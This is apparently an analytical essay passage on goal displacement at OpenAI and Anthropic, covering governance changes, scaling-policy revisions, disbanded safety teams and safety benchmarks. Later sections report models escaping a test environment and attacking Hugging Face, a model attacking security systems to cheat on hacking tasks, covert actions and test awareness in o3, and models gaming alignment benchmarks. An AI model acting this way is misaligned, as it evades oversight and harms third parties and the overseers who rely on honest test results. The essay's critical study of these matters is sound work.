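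In a less noticed change, the 2021 return described building general-purpose AI as OpenAI's mission. In 2019 OpenAI had presented building AGI as the main way to make sure that people benefited from it. A means had become the goal, at least on paper. The 2024 text reversed this, so the series does not show a steady shift from public benefit towards profit.

### Whether the aims were ever firm

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit for ever. If the founders had no firm commitment to non-profit status, then abandoning it would not be a case of goal displacement.

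The court did not decide which side's account of OpenAI's promises was right. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Free Press Journal, Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win because the deadline for suing was a question of fact.

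The emails support OpenAI on two points. The founders did not regard openness as permanent, and they were never firmly attached to the non-profit form. Even before the launch, Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. OpenAI also said publicly, on an early web page, that it expected to keep some technologies private because of safety concerns, though it would not keep information private "for private benefit".

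But openness and the non-profit form were both means to other aims. OpenAI's launch announcement presented freedom from financial obligations as a way to concentrate on benefiting people, and Sutskever valued openness partly because it helped recruitment. The aims that matter for the test are benefit to humanity and safety. The founders wrote about these in private as well as in public, and their private correspondence from 2015 suggests that they were not just pretending. The argument that the aims were never firm explains the loss of openness in 2018 well, but it does not explain why OpenAI promised investors in 2019 that the mission would come first, then proposed ending that priority five years later.

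### Whether money has become the end

The December 2024 plan comes closest to meeting the three conditions for goal displacement. OpenAI's founders seem to have meant its stated end. OpenAI took on investors as a means to that end and promised in writing to put the mission ahead of their returns. When investors made their money conditional on different terms, the board proposed to drop that promise while still declaring the same mission. Not For Private Gain describes the final arrangement as commercial goals "elevated from means to end".

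OpenAI made the proposal publicly and explained its reasons, which people do not usually do when a means has quietly replaced an end. The proposal was also about who would control later decisions. A company whose profits no longer come second to its mission can more easily neglect the mission, but the change alone does not show that it has. Evidence of displacement would be particular decisions that put money ahead of the mission.

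Testimony at Musk's trial, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), gives at least two counterexamples. Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He also said that nobody in the company had pushed back. Nobody has disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. A short delay to an unimportant model would have cost the company little, so it would be weak evidence of how the company acts when a delay would cost it a lot.

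Andhov and Murray call the change mission drift. They argue that OpenAI put safeguards in place at each stage, but that a small group of funders, commercial partners and the need for capital weakened them. Andhov thinks the mission has moved into a foundation with no direct control over the business. That is right about daily operations but understates the foundation's power to appoint directors and stop a release. The more serious problem is that, apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards after the conversion, so they were supposed to supervise themselves.

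In September 2026 OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, then founded a non-profit laboratory for such work and later tested advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he has no duty to its shareholders. A company that wanted a compliant foundation would have had little reason to choose someone known for taking catastrophic risks seriously. The appointment makes it less plausible that OpenAI has simply drifted towards profit. However, the committee consists of part-time directors and appeared to lack permanent staff when Not For Private Gain published its review that month, and one new member cannot fill that gap.

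The foundation's spending is harder to interpret. In 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, and by August it said it had made good progress towards that amount. This is a large sum for a charity with a small staff, but only about 0.5 per cent of the foundation's stake, which was then worth close to $200 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent, which would be $10 billion here. A slow start proves little, because the foundation is new and its wealth is in shares that are not easy to sell.

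Even generous grants would not settle whether OpenAI has kept its original purpose. Andhov and Murray point out that this purpose concerned how people develop and distribute AI, not the charitable use of the proceeds. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the foundation had staff for safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part that ensured safety. If the directors come to think of the foundation mainly as a donor, they may not use its powers over the company.

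### How much money the mission needed

OpenAI says its mission stayed the same but turned out to cost more than anyone had expected. This is a convincing explanation for the 2019 change. Donors had given $137 million towards an estimated need of $10 billion, and Musk, the harshest critic of what followed, had himself called for billions a year. Later progress confirmed that computing power mattered as much as Sutskever had thought. A laboratory that refused investors on principle would probably have fallen far behind within a few years.

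The explanation becomes harder to check as the sums grow. In 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. By December 2024 OpenAI needed more capital than it had imagined, and in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it closed a funding round of $122 billion, twelve times its 2019 estimate for the whole project. OpenAI, like the hypothetical laboratory's directors, should be able to name the sum it needs, even though honest estimates often prove too low and rivals were spending on the same scale. But it now describes its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", which implies that there is no sum after which it could stop raising money.

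The explanation also assumes that OpenAI must build AGI itself. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. On that view, the mission could succeed even if OpenAI never finished the work, and would then need much less money, though investors would not get the returns they had paid for. OpenAI's need for so much capital therefore depends on its case for staying at the front of the field.

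## When competing at the frontier is the means to safety

Anthropic has a more developed case than OpenAI for staying at the frontier, because its founders made that position part of their plan for safety. Seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic now builds some of the most capable models in the world while warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. It sees no contradiction in this, because it regards being at the frontier as a means of making AI safe.

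### The argument and its premises

Most of the argument appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and the company's leaders have added to it since. It runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Research on making such AI safe requires access to the most capable models.
3. A company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law.
4. A company that cares about safety should therefore stay at the frontier.

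In the 2023 essay, Anthropic described rapid progress as a predictable result of the growing amount of computation used in training. It might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but thought it had to prepare for the one it expected. In a later passage, quoted by the online commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

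Progress of this kind still depends on someone buying computing power. Members of Anthropic's founding team had helped discover how reliably models improve with size, and had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Anthropic has since become a very large buyer of computing power. The claim that AI would arrive on the same schedule without Anthropic is therefore harder to believe now than when the company was a small laboratory.

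Anthropic gives several reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work on small models. Researchers also need to know how those methods change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, experiments on them may be the only way to prove it.

These are good reasons to have access to models near the frontier, but they do not require a company to be first or to sell anything. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The cost of computing links research to commerce, because sales and investors have to cover it.

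Anthropic calls its hoped-for influence on rivals a "race to the top". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the idea in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. In the text reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the forces behind such a race are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier.

There is some evidence that competing at the frontier lets a developer influence safety standards. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the idea came partly from people who were not building frontier models. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) credited a framework that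 Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, were developing. Outsiders could design the standard, but it may not have been taken seriously until a leading company adopted it.

### Why a lead is hard to give up

A company learns within hours that a rival has released a better model, but it may never know whether it has made a catastrophe less likely, because a year without one could be due to good work or luck. The company therefore gives priority to the aim whose results it can see, as a church might focus on attendance because it can't measure faith.

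Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in a 2023 essay. It wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but feared that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that it does not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

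A further difficulty is that anyone who believes the argument can count a loss of position as a loss of safety. Suppose a company could delay a model for three months to improve its safeguards. Its staff estimate that this would cut the chance of the model causing a catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. They put the chance of a catastrophe from rivals' models at 5 per cent, and they worry that falling behind would leave the company with less influence over those rivals. The delay reduces the total risk only if it adds less to the rivals' risk than it removes from the company's own:

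0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 percentage points

A manager should wait if they think the lost influence would raise the rivals' risk from 5 to 5.1 per cent, but release the model now if they think it would raise it to 5.3 per cent. The staff can test the new safeguards, but no test can distinguish 5.1 from 5.3 per cent. Releasing the model may be right, but a manager who wants safety and one who wants to win can both defend it with the same calculation. The more dangerous the rivals seem, the smaller the assumed loss of influence needs to be to justify releasing it.

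People who value a lead as a means should therefore be able to name what would make them give it up, as Joseph Rotblat could on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic named its own condition in 2023. In what it called a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's role would be to prove the danger and sound the alarm. It said it should assume this scenario might be real until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. It also warned that such a world might look safe until very powerful systems existed, in which case the decisive evidence would come late.

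Other observations would weaken the argument sooner:

- Rivals bring their releases forward because of Anthropic's, so its participation speeds up the progress it considers inevitable.
- Researchers find that models a year behind the frontier serve safety work just as well.
- Rivals copy Anthropic when it loosens its commitments but not when it tightens them.
- Anthropic gains a clear lead and does not use any of it to slow down.

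The most telling sign would be whether a company ever uses its lead to be more cautious. A lead gives the company time for caution, but it gains nothing from that time if it never uses it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to settle in advance when safety would take priority. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train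 or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that general commitment.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever its ability to build models outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures | If it has a clear lead and cannot strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close rivals can do so and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs |
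| Rivals' dangerous models | Do not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous | May count in favour of going ahead, if Anthropic explains its reasoning and its board and trust approve |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required before training or release | Goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on, but "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to admit there when a model poses a serious risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

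Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, tests had proved too crude to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not settle the question, and a slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

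The policy's main justification is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had considered a version of this argument in 2023 and rejected it. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote in its first policy ruled out using the danger of other companies' models as a reason to lower the required safeguards. Anthropic already had rivals then. The main differences by 2026 were that governments had still not stepped in and that the levels where safeguards become very expensive were much closer. Crude tests are a reason to find better tests or to be more careful in doubtful cases, as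 Anthropic says it was, but they are not a reason for a company to go ahead once it knows that its safeguards fall short.

The new promises leave out the situation Anthropic considered likely, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. They are also hard to trigger. Anthropic promises to delay because of its lead only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. In a close race, that evidence will rarely exist. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and the original pledge was valuable because Anthropic gave some of it up.

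Anthropic can answer that keeping the pledge might itself have been goal displacement. If a lone pause makes the world less safe, a company that pauses anyway because its policy requires it resembles Merton's officials. The answer is reasonable, but it assumes that a pause would only slow one company. A leading developer that stopped and explained why would also give governments the kind of alarm that Anthropic promised in 2023.

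The revision does not meet all three conditions for goal displacement. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons, and said that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, so it had not chosen its position over safety in an actual conflict. But it had removed a rule that would have determined its choice in such a conflict, much as OpenAI's board proposed to do in December 2024.

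### The statement and the share offering

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds more powerful AI) "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

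More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Some signatories campaign to stop the development of advanced AI, others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want to accelerate it, and several run AI companies. The variety of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they would not agree on what the company should have done instead.

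Anthropic published the February revision with an explanation and a record of the changes, so the word "quietly" does not fit. The accusation about self-improvement is stronger. In 2023 Anthropic listed the use of AI in AI research among the things that could make the transition dangerously fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering prospectus, describes such use as the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at this, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

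Many of Anthropic's replies rely on the race-to-the-top argument. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and that it has stayed true to its vision. Amodei had already answered similar charges from Calvin, who listed huge purchases of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the February revision and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the revision as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the bill and some of its public comments, including the remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

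Nate Soares, who signed the statement, makes an objection that accepts more of Anthropic's premises. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely takes on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that make this necessary, though he does not claim to know whether building it is right. His argument suggests that, if the race is only a regrettable means, Anthropic should be judged by whether it works as hard to end the race as to win it.

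Resource dependence would make a long pause far more expensive for Anthropic now than in 2023, whatever its managers believe about safety. Its share offering raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It therefore needs years of growing revenue to pay for those contracts.

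Ordinary shareholders will have little direct say in how Anthropic is run. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares lets the founders largely control the company for as long as enough of them stay. This protects Anthropic from investors who would want it to drop its safety work, but it also means that few people could correct the founders if they came to value the lead for its own sake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). One resignation cannot show what most of the staff think, but five people who know the company, three of them former employees, also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees.

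Anthropic's prospectus gives investors unusually severe warnings, including that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). These warnings are weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because American companies must disclose serious risks and can be sued for omitting them.

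### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's best evidence is a list of decisions that he says helped safety and cost Anthropic a good deal. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that the costs were substantial. But a company can sacrifice money and keep its lead, and only sacrificing the lead tests whether leading has become an end in itself.

The dispute with the Pentagon harmed Anthropic. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. In August, another federal court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional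 retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026).

A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms. But Anthropic was defending limits on how a customer uses its models, and those limits did not require it to develop the models more slowly. It also did not object to military work as such. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names it among several companies that once banned military uses and later sought defence partnerships.

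Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China and supports controls on exports to that country. It loses customers through the refusal, and the controls may keep some actors from gaining dangerous abilities. The controls also hold back competitors, so a company that only wanted to stay ahead might support them too. Anthropic took a political risk by backing California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. But the law also binds its large rivals, so it did little to change Anthropic's position relative to them.

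Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are a better sign. Amodei says that the company strengthened them after worrying results in trials and after blocking possible attempts at misuse. The safeguards use computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate scientists, who can go to a competitor. They also protect Anthropic from the blame it would face after an attack, so its interests and public safety partly coincide.

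Publishing safety research hurts a developer commercially less than it seems to. Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, so its publications give away little of its lead. They also help it recruit researchers, and by its own account safety techniques often make a product more valuable. Publishing findings that embarrass the company does more harm, as does letting outside evaluators criticise it.

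Anthropic came first among nine companies in the 2026 safety index, with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The race to the top requires a leader that does better than its competitors, and Anthropic does so on the index's measures. It is less clear whether the others are following. In July, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described movement in the opposite direction.

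Anthropic had the first version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back and gave up a chance to be first. This is its earliest and clearest sacrifice of competitive position. The company was then young and didn't have hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, so the decision is good evidence of its founders' intentions at the time but weaker evidence of how they would choose today.

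Amodei's recent example is the delayed release of Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models. Such a delay reduces sales and gives rivals time to catch up in the market. But a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, and by Calvin's account Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Holding back a product may therefore slow the company's research very little. In Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's list, none of the decisions is a pause in developing a more capable model. Anthropic promised that sacrifice in its original policy, and it is the one that would end the company's lead.

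## When safety work is kept in form but loses its effect

A developer that never pauses can still employ safety researchers, test its models and publish reports on their risks. This work protects people only if it affects what the company builds or releases. Two kinds of decoupling can keep it from having that effect. In policy–practice decoupling, the kind seen in OpenAI's tax returns, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it does little to achieve its purpose.

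### Policies that outsiders expect

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why an organisation would adopt a policy and then ignore it. Every organisation needs governments, funders and clients to regard it as properly run, so it sets up the departments and procedures they expect. When these get in the way of daily work, managers keep them on paper, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid inspecting the results closely. American schools kept careful records of teachers' certificates and pupils' courses but rarely checked what happened in the classroom. Meyer and Rowan thought such organisations replace difficult goals with ones they can easily certify: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning."

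Leaders can exploit the gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, though ignoring a foolish policy may do no harm. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in 2001 that some American companies announced share buybacks and then did not carry them out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added the idea of means–ends decoupling in 2012. They thought it was spreading because donors, regulators and the public increasingly demand proof that organisations keep their promises. A company may respond by putting every employee through ethics training and recording who attended, without knowing whether the training reduces bribery. Frank Wijen argued in 2014 that reducing one kind of decoupling can worsen the other, because strict, uniform environmental rules make companies comply but can also stop a farm or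 factory from doing what would work best locally.

Neither kind amounts to goal displacement unless managers learn that the work no longer serves safety and keep it for the reassurance it gives.

### Auditing the system instead of the thing

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how checking can become a ritual. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. An auditor cannot judge whether a hospital treated every patient well, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for monitoring treatment and whether its records show that staff use it. The hospital learns to produce good records. It may set up an office that deals with the auditors and shields the doctors from them, or the doctors may start to organise their work around what the auditors want to see.

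Auditing procedures and records is often reasonable, because nobody can inspect every weld in a ship and missing records are a sign of missing work. It helps if the auditor also cuts open a few welds, but this kind of direct check is harder with AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of their models. Financial auditors, by contrast, broadly agree on what counts as revenue. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety policy and still not know whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

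### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly set up teams for safety or for its wider mission and later broken them up.

| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Started July 2023, dissolved May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Closed October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public | Started September 2024, closed February 2026 |
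| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing protections | Started October 2023; reportedly closed July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The Superalignment team is the clearest test of whether practice matched policy, because OpenAI promised it a specific share of computing power, 20 per cent of what the company had "secured to date", over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised share.

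OpenAI had a partial defence, since it had given itself four years and the team lasted ten months. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and went on to use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years:

team's share = 20 ÷ (100 + 200 + 400 + 800) = 1.3 per cent

OpenAI could therefore have kept its word and still given the team a tiny part of its computing. In the summer of 2024, after the team had gone, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing for safety work across the whole company. That could be a much larger amount, but it covers any work that OpenAI chooses to call safety. By August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour added about 20 per cent to the computing those models used, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical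 capabilities* (2026). This monitoring is valuable and could fairly count as safety work, but OpenAI had promised the original 20 per cent for research on future systems.

The two smaller closures are weaker evidence. The AGI Readiness team broke up when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to publish more freely. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. The Mission Alignment team had only six or seven members. OpenAI described its closure as routine reorganisation, and the team's leader stayed on as "chief futurist".

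Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle separate risks, and disagree mainly about whether these people still form a team.

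Spreading safety work this way can strengthen it. A separate team may act like Power's audit office, writing reports that let everyone else carry on as before. A safety researcher who works beside the engineers training a model can notice a problem earlier and get it fixed without waiting for a formal review. The engineers also cannot assume safety is somebody else's job.

The danger of placing researchers inside a product team is that they answer to a manager who has a launch date to meet. The Challenger commission found this arrangement at NASA's Marshall center, where the head of safety and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the shuttle's hardware. Specialists may also each judge the risk in their own area acceptable while nobody considers how the risks combine. Jain's role could prevent both problems if Jain has the power to stop a launch and enough staff to examine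 it, neither of which an organisation chart shows.

### How a test for human overseers became a score for models

Means–ends decoupling is easiest to see in measurement. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

Such research needs questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone but whose answers somebody knows, so that the researchers can tell whether the supervision worked. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34 per cent correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. A researcher can give such a non-specialist an AI assistant, or two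 assistants that argue for different answers. The arrangement helps people find the truth if the non-specialist then gets many more questions right, but not if they are easily persuaded of wrong answers.

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers got right and most non-specialists got wrong. Because the questions were difficult, developers began using them to show how much their models knew. In September 2024 OpenAI advertised that its o1 model had outscored people with doctorates on these questions. Baack and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond was one of the few benchmarks widely used in 2025 release announcements. By the end of that year the best models scored above 90 per cent.

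Nobody misused the questions, which are a good test of scientific knowledge. Google DeepMind researchers also used GPQA for its original purpose in 2024, in experiments where AI models debated in front of a weaker judge. But the score doesn't measure whether people can supervise the model. A higher score means the model can answer more questions whose answers most people cannot check, which makes the problem Rein and colleagues wanted to study more urgent. High scores have also made the questions less useful for studying that problem. If an assistant is right more than nine times in ten, a non-specialist can do well by simply agreeing with it, so researchers have to instruct the model to argue for wrong answers.

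### Safety scores that rise with ability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of a few dozen models a capability score, which was a weighted average of its results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to choose the weights that captured the most variation between models, about three quarters of the total. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

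Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, each had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with capability. GPQA, which Ren and colleagues included because of its original purpose, also correlated strongly with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, correlated much less. More capable models were rated less safe on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

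The choice of formula can decide whether a safety score tracks ability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always says it is 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another always says it is certain and is right 90 per cent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is overconfident by 10 percentage points. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

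first model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

second model: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10

An overconfident model can get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one if it knows more. A company that reported only the Brier score could therefore present a gain in knowledge as progress on honesty about uncertainty. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing", although a company can do it by accident.

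A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models really give fewer false answers, people benefit. But the score would then have improved without any safety research, so the improvement is not evidence that such research worked. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve.

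Their figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since found ways to separate the two. MASK (Ren and others, 2025) first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty that has since become more prominent. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. References to being tested also became more common in the model's reasoning, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.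 Cotra similarly writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game alignment benchmarks.

Developers can still design more informative tests. OpenAI based one on the Hugging Face attack, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks, so it didn't score well merely by refusing to work. Astra may have recognised the trap, but the test at least measured the behaviour that had caused harm.

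### A sound conclusion from a weak case

Safety reports, like those Anthropic publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy, combine many such measurements into a judgement about risk. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report is 186 pages long and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of linked claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably limit the harm if it occurred. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

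METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

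An inspector who passes a bridge after a poor inspection may be right because few lorries cross it, but the inspection won't show when the traffic has become too heavy. If Jurkovic and colleagues are correct, Anthropic's conclusion was similarly sound for its models in July, but the work described in the report gave little protection against stronger models. This is close to means–ends decoupling, though it need not be anyone's fault, because no developer has a reliable way to rule out hidden misalignment.

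The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

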